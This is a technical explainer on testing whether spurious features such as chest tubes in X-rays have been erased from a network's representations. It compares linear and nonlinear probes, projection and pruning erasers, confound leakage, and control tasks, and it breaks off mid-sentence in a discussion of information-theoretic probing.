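# Choosing a probe to test whether an artifact has been removed from a neural network's representation

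## What does it mean to remove an artifact, and how does a probe check it?

Removing an artifact means editing a trained neural network so that it stops relying on an input feature it should never have used. Engineers often edit the numbers the network computes between its input and its answer. They then train a smaller classifier, called a probe, on the edited numbers to see whether it can still find the feature. If the probe fails, they call the feature removed. How strongly that failure supports their conclusion depends on the probe, and researchers have not settled which one to use.

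An artifact is a feature of the input that correlates with the label in the training data without being a legitimate reason for it. Artifacts are also called shortcuts, spurious features, confounders or "Clever Hans" features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces such correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a network can classify many birds correctly by recognising water. Others come from how the data was sampled, as when only the waterbird photographs in a collection carry a photographer's signature. Ordinary training does not steer a network away from either kind, because the network receives images and labels but no explanation of why an image has its label. Whether a feature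 is legitimate depends on the task. If the user wanted to classify birds by habitat, the water would be legitimate and the plumage would be the artifact.

### The chest tube

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, also called a drain (Graf, Sitek et al., 2020, *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*), and the tube shows on any X-ray taken while it is in place. A hospital archive therefore holds many pneumothorax images of patients whom doctors have already treated. A network trained on such an archive can do well by looking for the tube, but it will then do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon et al., 2020) reports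 a marked drop in performance on pneumothorax images without tubes, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte et al., 2022) reports the same on a second dataset.

A network computes in layers. The first layer takes the pixels, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last one outputs a probability of pneumothorax. The numbers that a layer produces for an image are the layer's activations. Each position in this list of numbers is a unit (or neuron), and the whole list, treated as a vector, is the image's representation at that layer. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, produce a small grid of numbers for every channel, and engineers often average each grid to get one number per channel.

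If the network relies on the tube, some trace of the tube must be present in the representation at every layer through which the decision passes. An eraser is any operation on a representation meant to delete that trace. It changes the activations and leaves the trained weights alone. Another option is to discard every image with a tube and retrain, but Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that this also discards the useful content of those images, and that retraining may take a great deal of computation.

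### Erasing by projection

Anders and colleagues call their eraser Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. They assume that the artifact corresponds to a direction in representation space, so that images with a tube lie further along that direction than images without one. P-ClArC estimates the direction and then moves every representation to the same position along it.

The engineer first picks a layer and collects the representations of images with and without the tube. The images should all come from one class, say pneumothorax. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the tube is correlated with the disease, so comparing across classes would give a direction that mixes the two. Next, Anders and colleagues train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups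 of points with a flat boundary, to distinguish the images with a tube from those without. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, scaled to length one, is the artifact direction *v*. Delzer and Bender prefer another estimate because it handled noise better in experiments by Pahde and colleagues. They divide the covariance between the representations and the tube labels by the variance of the labels. For yes-or-no labels, this equals the mean representation with a tube minus the mean without.

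The last ingredient is a reference point *z*, the mean representation of the images without a tube. The eraser then replaces each representation *a* by

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The first term strips from *a* the part that lies along *v*. The second puts in the part of *z* that lies along *v*. Written another way, *h(a)* = *a* − (*v*·*a* − *v*·*z*)*v*: measure how far the image sits from the reference along the artifact direction, and move it back by exactly that much.

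An example with two units shows how this works. Let *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and let *z* = (6, 8), so the reference position is *v*·*z* = 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. Suppose a tube moves a representation a distance of 5 along *v*, which adds 3 to the first unit and 4 to the second. The last column of the table shows pruning, the other kind of eraser, which is covered next.

| Image | Representation | Position along *v* | After projection | After pruning unit 2 |
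|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, no tube | (2, 11) | 10 | (2, 11) | (2, 0) |
| Patient A, with tube | (5, 15) | 15 | (2, 11) | (5, 0) |
| Patient B, no tube | (1, 13) | 11 | (0.4, 12.2) | (1, 0) |

Projection returns patient A's second image to exactly where the first one was. It also shifts the image of patient B, who has no tube, because that image was one step beyond the reference. Anders and colleagues assume that the network encodes everything else in directions perpendicular to *v*, and that images without the artifact hardly vary along *v*. If both assumptions hold, projection leaves clean images almost unchanged. Delzer and Bender doubt that they hold when the dataset is small or the network has entangled its features. They add that a single projection treats all classes alike, although an artifact for one class may be a valid clue for another.

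The projection is inserted as an extra layer between the chosen layer and the next. For a plain logistic regression, Anders and colleagues show that this is equivalent to replacing the weights *w* with (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*w* and adjusting the constant term, so the corrected model's output does not change when the input moves along *v*. Any later fine-tuning should update only the layers after the projection, because Delzer and Bender warn that the earlier layers may otherwise learn to encode the artifact in a new direction that the projection does not remove. The projection is one kind of linear eraser. Another, LEACE, changes a representation as little as possible while preventing linear classifiers from detecting the erased concept.

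### Erasing by pruning units

Pruning removes units instead of directions. The engineer ranks the units of a layer by how strongly each is associated with the artifact, for instance by the difference between its average activation on images with a tube and on images without one. The engineer then sets the top-ranked units to zero for every image. The method takes little compute and is easy to explain because it doesn't require fitting a direction and leaves the remaining units unchanged.

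Pruning works cleanly only if the artifact is confined to a few units that encode little else. In the table, the second unit responds more strongly to the tube, so it is the one to prune. Patient A's two images still differ afterwards, 2 against 5, because the tube also raised the first unit's activation. Pruning the second unit also destroys everything else it encoded about either patient. *NeuronTune* (2025), a method for finding units affected by a spurious feature, assumes that each unit generally mixes spurious and valid content, and that in real networks the mixture is typically nonlinear.

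Pruning can leave a network almost as sensitive to artifacts as it was before. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a melanoma classifier in which some units responded to rulers, coloured plasters or reddened skin, none of which should influence a diagnosis. The researchers pruned 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output, and accuracy on clean melanoma images rose slightly. But when they tinted clean images red, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images still fell by more than 20 percentage points, and pruning had reduced the sensitivity to artifacts only a little. Retraining on images with artificially added artifacts reduced that sensitivity strongly.

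One way to test whether an artifact is gone is to look at the network's answers, as in that experiment. This requires a way to add the artifact to an image, which is easy with a red tint and harder with a tube that runs between the ribs. The more common test is to examine the representation itself.

### The usual check

The word "probe" in this sense goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who trained a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer of an image network. They compared the probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once, and took care that the measuring never altered the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, later set out the parts that every such experiment has: an original model, the representations from one of its layers, a probing classifier, a dataset with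 labels for the property of interest, and a measure of performance. To test an eraser, the engineer adds one part, the eraser itself, and goes through these steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in it changes from here on. Run a set of X-rays through it, record the representation of each at the chosen layer, and apply the eraser.
2. Label every image for the artifact: tube or no tube. The diagnosis plays no part.
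3. Train a new probe on some of the erased representations to predict the tube label.
4. Score the probe on images that it has not seen, from patients who did not appear in training.
5. Compare the score with a baseline, the score of a predictor that ignores the representation.

The second step is harder than it seems because datasets seldom come with labels for drains. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students go through X-rays by hand until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. It takes less work to train a network on hand-made labels and let it label the rest. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used such automatic labels for the images without pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They found images labelled "no drain" in which a drain was plainly visible. Wrong labels in the training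 or test data can make a probe look worse at finding drains than it is, which makes the removal method look more effective than it is.

The baseline in the fifth step is usually the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. By Pedersen and colleagues' counts, 13,410 of the 25,596 test images in NIH-CXR14 have no drain, so the majority baseline is 52.4%, and a probe that scores 53% has detected almost nothing. If 95% of the images in a collection lack a tube, even a score of 94% is below the baseline. Leakage is the amount by which the probe beats the baseline after erasure. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a new eraser, measures it as the test accuracy of a freshly trained probe minus the majority baseline. A value near zero means that *this probe* can no longer recover the information.

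An eraser could eliminate leakage by setting every activation to zero, but this would ruin the network. Researchers therefore also report how well a probe can still predict what the eraser should have preserved, such as the diagnosis. *MANCE* sets a limit on this damage in advance and compares erasers under the same limit.

### Accuracy and log loss

A probe can detect information about the tube without beating the majority baseline's accuracy. Suppose 30 of 100 held-out images have a tube, so always predicting "no tube" is 70% accurate. The probe splits the images into two groups of 50, with tubes in 24 images of the first group and 6 of the second, and assigns each image its group's tube rate, 48% or 12%. Both are below 50%, so the probe predicts "no tube" for every image and also scores 70%. Accuracy therefore shows no leakage, even though tubes are four times as common in the first group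 as in the second.

Log loss detects this because it scores the probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true answer, averaged over all the images. Lower is better, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The matching baseline, which predicts the overall rate of 30% for every image, has a log loss of 0.88 bits per image. The probe's log loss is 0.76, so it has recovered 0.12 bits per image that accuracy did not detect.

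Log loss also has a weakness, because it penalizes confident mistakes severely. A probe that ranks images well but gives overconfident probabilities can score worse than the baseline. Pedersen and colleagues trained 17 linear probes on a frozen chest X-ray network to predict disease, and found good ranking but overconfident probabilities.

### Kinds of probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Its boundary between "tube" and "no tube" is flat, which means a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Training one with log loss is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. If a linear probe trained on enough data can't detect the tube, bad luck in training is unlikely to be the reason.

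A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between the representation and the answer. The hidden units apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sums, so an MLP can learn a rule that no flat boundary can express, such as "there is a tube when these two activations are both high or both low". Training an MLP is less dependable than training a linear probe, because two runs from different starting points can produce different probes. The probe in *MANCE* has two layers with a hidden size of 128.

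Kernel classifiers keep examples from the training set and classify a new representation by its similarity to them. With the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, similarity decreases with the squared distance between two representations, at a rate the user sets. The boundary can curve around clusters of any shape. The simpler k-nearest-neighbours method finds the few stored examples closest to the new one and assigns their most common label.

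A probe family is all the classifiers of one kind that an engineer is prepared to try. Families differ in capacity, meaning how complicated a function they can express and learn from the available data. Many tests of erasers use the linear family. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) warns that a representation can become almost unreadable to a linear probe while the artifact still affects decisions, because its effects may remain in nonlinear form or be spread over other units. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore uses nonlinear probes. Its main probe is a five-layer MLP, the strongest found in its search. It also tests the erased representations with a four-layer MLP, an RBF-kernel classifier and k-nearest neighbours, in case one family misses what another would detect.

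Adding capacity to a probe can instead make it overfit. Alain and Bengio raised this concern about probes with too many input features, since a very large model can fit even random labels, which would make the measurement meaningless. Their results also show how much a probe's score depends on the form in which information is stored. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, a linear probe misclassified 99% of validation images when given the raw input and 31% when given the output of the last block of layers. The later layers cannot contain information about the image that the input lacked, but they store the information in a form that a linear probe can read.

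Suppose that after projection a linear probe cannot detect the chest tube but a five-layer MLP can. Which probe family should the engineer use to decide whether the artifact has been removed?

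## Why can a weak probe and a strong probe give opposite verdicts?

Both results can be correct, because the linear probe can only draw a flat boundary between images with a tube and images without one, while the five-layer MLP can draw a far more flexible one. An artificial layer with two units shows how far the results can diverge.

### A tube that no linear probe can detect

Suppose every image is represented by one of four equally common points, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1). An image has a tube exactly when its two coordinates have the same sign. Half the images have a tube, so the baseline predicts 50% for every image and has a log loss of 1 bit.

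A linear probe computes a score *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and converts it into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the image contains a tube. Its log loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) on an image with a tube and log₂(1 + eˢ) on one without.

| Point | Tube | Score of a linear probe | Score of a small MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ | 5 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | *b* − *w*₁ − *w*₂ | 5 |
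| (1, −1) | no | *b* + *w*₁ − *w*₂ | −5 |
| (−1, 1) | no | *b* − *w*₁ + *w*₂ | −5 |

The two linear scores for images with a tube average to *b*, and so do the two for images without one. Both loss formulas are convex, which means that their graphs curve upwards, so two different scores cost more on average than two scores that both equal their mean. The probe therefore does best when both weights are zero and every image gets the score *b*. The average loss is then

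$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{-b})+\tfrac12\log_2(1+e^{b}),$$

which is smallest at *b* = 0, where it equals exactly 1 bit. The best linear probe is the baseline itself, however many images the engineer collects, although on accuracy a linear probe can reach 75% by cutting off one corner.

An MLP with two hidden units classifies every image correctly. One hidden unit computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and the other max(0, −*x*₁ − *x*₂). Their sum is 2 when the coordinates have the same sign and 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 5 gives the scores in the last column, which correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. The MLP's log loss is about 0.01 bits.

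The mean representation is (0, 0) both with and without a tube, so a linear eraser has no artifact direction to estimate and removes nothing. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), LEACE guarantees that after erasure no linear predictor does better than the best constant prediction under convex losses. The four clusters already meet this condition before erasure.

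If we add a third unit whose activation is the product *x*₁*x*₂, a linear probe can detect the tube perfectly, because the product is 1 with a tube and −1 without. The artifact direction is then the third axis, and projection sets the third coordinate to −1 for every image. The linear probe falls from a perfect score to the baseline, but the small MLP is still right every time because it uses only the first two coordinates. An engineer who ran only the linear probe would report that the artifact had been completely removed.

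Trained networks seem to contain arrangements like this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its representations reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. The survey uses the case to argue that the choice of feature matters. The four clusters suggest why color was harder for a linear probe. A stone is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move, which is the same-sign rule again.

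*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a more extreme gap in language models. Two standard, nearly linear readouts rank possible answers using an intermediate representation. In one combination of model and task, they placed the right answer in their top ten only 8.1% of the time, at any layer. A two-layer MLP did so 91.2% of the time on held-out inputs. The same MLP scored 34.6% on randomly assigned labels, so its capacity to memorise does not explain the gap.

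### What an unlimited probe measures

Weak probes miss a lot, but using the most powerful probe available is also a problem, for a reason that follows from a short argument in information theory.

Let *X* be the image, *T* the tube label and *R* = *f*(*X*) the representation. The mutual information *I*(*T*; *X*) is the number of bits by which the best possible predictor working from the image beats the baseline's log loss. *I*(*T*; *R*) is the same quantity for predictors working from the representation. Take any probe *q* on the representation. Someone who has only the image can compute *f*(*X*) and then apply *q*, which yields the same predictions with the same loss. Every score attainable from the representation is therefore attainable from the image, and so

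$$I(T;R)\le I(T;X).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. It requires that the network compute *R* from the image alone, without access to the label.

Suppose *f* is also invertible, so that some function *g* recovers each image from its representation. The same argument then applies in the other direction. Someone who has only the representation can compute *g*(*R*) and apply any predictor that works on images, so *I*(*T*; *X*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*). The two quantities are therefore equal, and the layer has lost no information about *T*.

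An unlimited probe would thus get the same score at every invertible layer of every network, even an untrained one with random weights. That score would match what the best tube detector could get on the original X-rays, so the engineer would learn only that tubes show up on X-rays. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation is a lossless encoding of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

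Whether real layers are lossless depends on the kind of network. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models send different texts to different representations. They found no two texts with the same representation in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. Although the hidden states determine the text, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) identifies computing it efficiently as the difficulty.

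Image networks do lose detail. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the variance in each convolutional layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from that layer's output. In seven of nine networks, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer whose filters span more than one position, but only 10% to 40% at the last such layer. At any depth, it recovered nearly all of the variance for layers that did not compress their input into fewer effective dimensions. For layers that did, larger decoders recovered more, so the low figures are lower bounds. The figures also cover all the variance in the input, and a network can discard most of the picture but still encode whether there is a tube.

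### Why deleting directions may delete nothing

A projection eraser moves every point to the same position along the artifact direction, so it is not invertible over the whole space. But the activations that real images produce do not fill the whole space, and the eraser loses information only if it merges some of those activations. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a representation can be thrown away without losing information. It studies models that convert a representation into a short list of scores, each meant to stand for a human concept such as "yellow belly", and classify from the scores alone. Such models can do well even when the concept directions are random.

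The derivation starts from the assumption that the activations, though they have *d* units, lie in a flat subspace of only *m* dimensions. Each activation vector is then *a* = *Uz*, where the *m* columns of *U* are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, and *z* holds the *m* coordinates that vary. Draw a random matrix *P* with *K* rows, where *K* is at least *m*, and compute *K* scores *c* = *Pa* = *PUz*. (The models also pass the scores through an invertible function such as tanh, which a decoder can undo first.) Write *M* for the product *PU*, which has *K* rows and *m* columns. If the entries of *P* come from a normal distribution, the columns of *M* are linearly independent with probability one, so the matrix *M*ᵀ*M* has an inverse and

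$$z=(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top c,\qquad a=Uz.$$

The decoder recovers the original activations exactly. If a layer has 2,048 units but its activations occupy only 100 dimensions, 100 random scores preserve all the information in them, even though the projection discards 1,948 dimensions.

Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to activations that lie on a curved surface with *m* dimensions. By a known theorem, enough random projections approximately preserve all distances on such a surface, and the number required grows in proportion to *m* but only with the logarithm of *d*. A sufficiently expressive MLP could then learn to undo the projection. They stress that activations may not always lie on such a surface.

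The result covers random directions, whereas an eraser chooses its direction to fit the artifact. If the activations fill a flat subspace that contains the artifact direction *v*, projecting out *v* destroys one coordinate, and no probe can recover it. If the set of activations is curved, the remaining coordinates may still determine the deleted one. In the example with the product unit, the eraser deleted the third coordinate, but the first two determine it, so the projection is invertible on the four points that occur. This could easily happen in a layer with thousands of units and few underlying dimensions, but how often it does is an empirical question.

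### What a strong probe's success can mean

Suppose that after projection a linear probe scores 52%, which is the baseline, and the five-layer MLP scores 80%. The MLP's success has at least three possible explanations, which require different responses.

The network may store the tube nonlinearly, as in the four clusters. If so, this is leakage in the ordinary sense, and the engineer needs a different eraser.

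The MLP may instead be using a legitimate feature that correlates with the drain. A probe that detects the collapsed lung predicts the drain better than the baseline does, even if the eraser has removed every trace of the drain itself. An eraser cannot prevent this without making the diagnosis less accurate.

Testing on held-out data largely rules out another explanation, often raised about large probes, that the MLP has memorised its training labels. Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each of 1,000 training images. A large enough MLP can fit all 1,000, but its expected accuracy on new images with new coin tosses is 50%, because the memorised labels give no information about the new ones. Memorising wastes capacity and can lower the held-out score, but it can raise that score above the baseline only by luck.

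The protection depends on the test images being independent of the training images. Hewitt and Liang's experiments show what happens when they are not. They gave every distinct word a random label and trained probes to predict it from the word's representation. Because words recur, a probe that had memorised the label of "dog" in training got it right again on new sentences. The ceiling on the score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. X-ray archives have the same problem if one patient's images fall on both sides of the split, since a probe can recognise the ribcage and recall the label. Such mistakes are common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage of various kinds in 17 research fields, affecting 294 papers. (Their "leakage" is the contamination of an evaluation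 by information that should be unavailable, which is a different thing from an artifact surviving an eraser.)

On properly separated data, an 80% score means the representation contains something that predicts the tube. The score does not show whether that something is the tube itself, or whether the rest of the network uses it.

### Which error matters depends on the claim

Most of the literature on probes grew out of attempts to show that a network encodes something, for instance that a language model represents grammar. The main risk in making such a claim is a false positive. If the representation still contains the whole input, a powerful probe can learn the grammar itself, and its success then reflects what the probe learned. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that with an arbitrarily powerful probe, a positive result can come from the probe's own expressive power. *How Do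 LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) chose linear probes for this reason when testing whether models encode direction and angle, even though nonlinear ones scored higher. Spiridonov and colleagues note that some researchers favour minimal probes, while others, such as Pimentel and colleagues, favour the most expressive probe available because a weak one underestimates the information in the representation.

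For an engineer who claims that an artifact is gone, a miss is the more serious error. It hardly matters whether the probe needed complex computation to find the tube, because the layers after the eraser are also nonlinear and may be able to do the same computation. A missed tube can mean that a hospital receives a classifier that still fails on untreated patients. After a false alarm, the engineer may keep erasing and make the diagnosis worse for no benefit, but that damage at least shows up in the task score.

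One suitable probe that finds the tube is enough to show that a layer encodes it in an accessible way, but showing that the tube is gone requires every probe the claim covers to fail. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the concept and the representation, which covers every possible probe. One clean success therefore refutes a claim of perfect erasure, but no finite number of failures proves it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a failed probe may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough.

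An expressive probe can also miss an artifact if it is trained badly. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an eraser, an MLP with four hidden layers, after which MLP probes scored at chance. A kernel classifier reached about 80% on the same data. When the researchers then reduced the dimension of the erased representation, new MLP probes did about as well as the kernel classifier. Reducing the dimension cannot have added information, so the earlier MLP probes failed because the problem was hard to train on. Relying on them alone would have led to the false conclusion that the concept had been removed.

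The same caution applies outside erasure, whenever someone claims that a representation lacks information. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that a vision model's features predicted physical quantities much less accurately in the most intense cases. Before concluding that the features resolve those cases poorly, the researchers replaced the linear probe with a two-layer MLP and a small transformer. The drop remained, which makes their conclusion considerably more credible than the linear result alone would have.

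This does not mean that a removal test should use an unlimited probe. If the artifact correlates with the diagnosis, zero mutual information is a very demanding standard, because a representation that predicts the diagnosis well will usually contain information about the artifact too. Even a representation that is independent of an attribute can reveal it to someone who knows the task label, as a small example in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows. Researchers therefore usually make the weaker claim that no classifier in a specified family can predict the concept, which is how *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines guardedness.

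### Inflation or leakage?

One experiment shows how much the choice of probe depends on the purpose of the test. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied networks that predict the properties of molecules. The aim was to measure how much such a network encodes about a molecule's geometry (the arrangement of its atoms) separately from its composition (the elements it is made of). Composition was the artifact, like the chest tube in an X-ray, so Steier first tried to erase it.

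Steier described each molecule by six numbers: the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and a standardised count of atoms. A linear regression then predicted every unit of the representation from these six numbers. Subtracting the prediction left a residual, the part of the representation that the regression could not explain:

$$X_{\text{geom}} = X - Z\hat\beta,$$

where *X* holds the representations of all the molecules, *Z* their compositions and β̂ the regression coefficients. To check the erasure, Steier trained probes to predict the average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. The score was *R*², the share of variance that a probe explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse.

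Ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, scored between −0.002 and −0.003 on residuals from six networks. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same residuals.

Steier calls the second result inflation, arguing that the residuals "should contain no relevant signal" and that the trees reconstructed what the regression had removed. Steier therefore recommends using linear probes on residuals. Someone testing a removal would conclude from the same numbers that the eraser had failed.

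The near-zero ridge score is weak evidence that composition is gone. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, so it is a linear function of the six predictors. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every linear function of the predictors on the data used for fitting, so the ridge probe would have scored about zero whatever else the residuals contained.

The trees' score would be a false alarm only if it came from something other than the residuals. Steier used five-fold cross-validation, which scores each probe on molecules left out of its training, so the trees could not have scored well just by memorising the labels of individual molecules. However, 1,931 of the 2,000 molecules share their formula with at least one other, and molecules with the same formula have the same average mass. The trees may have learned to recognise formulas and recall their masses,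 much as Hewitt and Liang's probes recalled the labels of words. Holding out whole formulas would show how much this contributed. But the trees could recognise a formula from a residual only if the residual carried information about the formula, which the regression was supposed to erase.

A probe's prediction is a function of its input, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about composition than the residual does. Calling a strong probe's result "reconstruction" therefore doesn't show that its score is inflated either. Steier explains that the regression removes only the linear part and that nonlinear functions of composition remain.

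Elsewhere, Steier treats a nonlinear probe's success as genuine. For the network ANI-2x, ridge regression on the residuals predicted an electronic property, the HOMO-LUMO gap, with an *R*² of 0.331, and an MLP reached 0.784. Steier concludes that the network encodes rich geometric information in a nonlinear form. But composition alone linearly explains 0.389 of the variance in that property, so a purely geometric residual can score at most 0.611 under Steier's own formula. The MLP exceeded that, so it must also have recovered some composition. Both results make sense if the residuals still contain composition in nonlinear form.

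That supports the leakage reading, but Steier's eraser may itself have added some of the composition information in the residuals. It subtracts from each molecule's representation a quantity calculated from that molecule's own composition, and it does this for test molecules too. The residual therefore depends on both the representation and the composition, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits its information to what the representation contained.

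*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) shows that regressing out a variable can add information about it to the features. For example, suppose a unit is 0 or 1 at random, with no relation to the tube. By chance its mean is 0.50 among images with a tube and 0.52 among the others. Subtracting each group's mean turns the values into −0.50 and 0.50 for images with a tube, and −0.52 and 0.48 for the rest. A decision tree can now use these small differences to identify every image with a tube, while a linear probe finds nothing because both groups average zero. In one demonstration on banking data, the researchers shuffled every feature to break any relation to the outcome, then regressed out the outcome itself. A small decision tree's score rose from 0.52 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* attributes another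 study's result to the same mechanism, after predictions there got slightly better when age, sex and education were removed.

It is uncertain how much of Steier's result this explains. Activations usually take many values, so the trick with the decimal place is less likely to work. Hamdan and colleagues found the effect with continuous features when their distributions were skewed, but the *R*² was only 0.23. They used at most 100 features, while the molecular representations have between 128 and 1,008 units. An easy check would settle the question by shuffling the representations among the molecules, repeating the regression, and training the trees again. If the trees still predict atomic mass, the eraser supplied the information. Steier's twelve robustness checks do not include this one.

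On either account the residuals contain composition, so the procedure failed as a removal when tested with trees. Steier's preference for linear probes is reasonable for the original purpose, comparing how accessible geometry is to a linear readout. But if linear probes were the general rule for erased representations, removal tests would miss the failures they are meant to find.

P-ClArC does not have this complication. It applies the same fixed function to every representation without using the image's tube label, so it cannot add label information. If an MLP detects the tube in images from new patients after P-ClArC, the information it used was already in the representation. An eraser that subtracts one mean from images with a tube and another from images without one may add label information, so it needs the shuffling check before anyone interprets its probe scores.

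## What do control tasks and selectivity say about a removal test?

Steier's residuals still need to be checked by shuffling the representations among the molecules while keeping the labels in place. A control task instead keeps the representations and replaces the labels with random ones, so the probe's score shows how much it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to separate what a language model's representation encodes from what the probe has learned.

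### Random labels for words

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means giving every word in a text one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The probe's input is one vector per word from ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word, choosing common tags more often so that each tag was about as frequent as in the real task.

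A control task must meet two conditions, structure and randomness. Structure means that the label depends only on the word, so a probe that has memorised each word's label can do well on new sentences. Randomness means that each word's label is drawn independently, so the labels of "dog" and "cat" give no clue to the label of "horse", and a probe can do well only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which leaves out structure. If every occurrence of a word got its own random label, all probes would score at chance on held-out text, and the control would not distinguish a weak probe from a strong one.

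Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang also measured it on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each distinct word is randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and it keeps that rule wherever it appears. The counterpart of the linear probe for this task is a bilinear probe, which multiplies the vectors of two words together through a matrix of weights.

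| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
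| Dependency | Same MLP with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe and the large MLP are about equally accurate (97.2% and 97.3%), but the MLP can also learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word. Its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's because the MLP could have memorised tags in the real task, although this doesn't prove that it did.

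Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on part of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also improved selectivity, but only at some strengths. Training on fewer sentences helped with part of speech but made the dependency probes much less accurate. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, didn't reliably make the MLPs more selective. Stopping training early made little difference on part of speech but helped the MLPs on dependencies.

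### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the search for selective probes. Their argument starts from an equation for the log loss of any probe:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}.$$

*H*(*T*) is the baseline's log loss, and *I*(*T*; *R*) is the mutual information between label and representation. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits the probe loses because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, so a probe can beat the baseline by at most *I*(*T*; *R*), and a better probe gives a closer estimate of the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the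 probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

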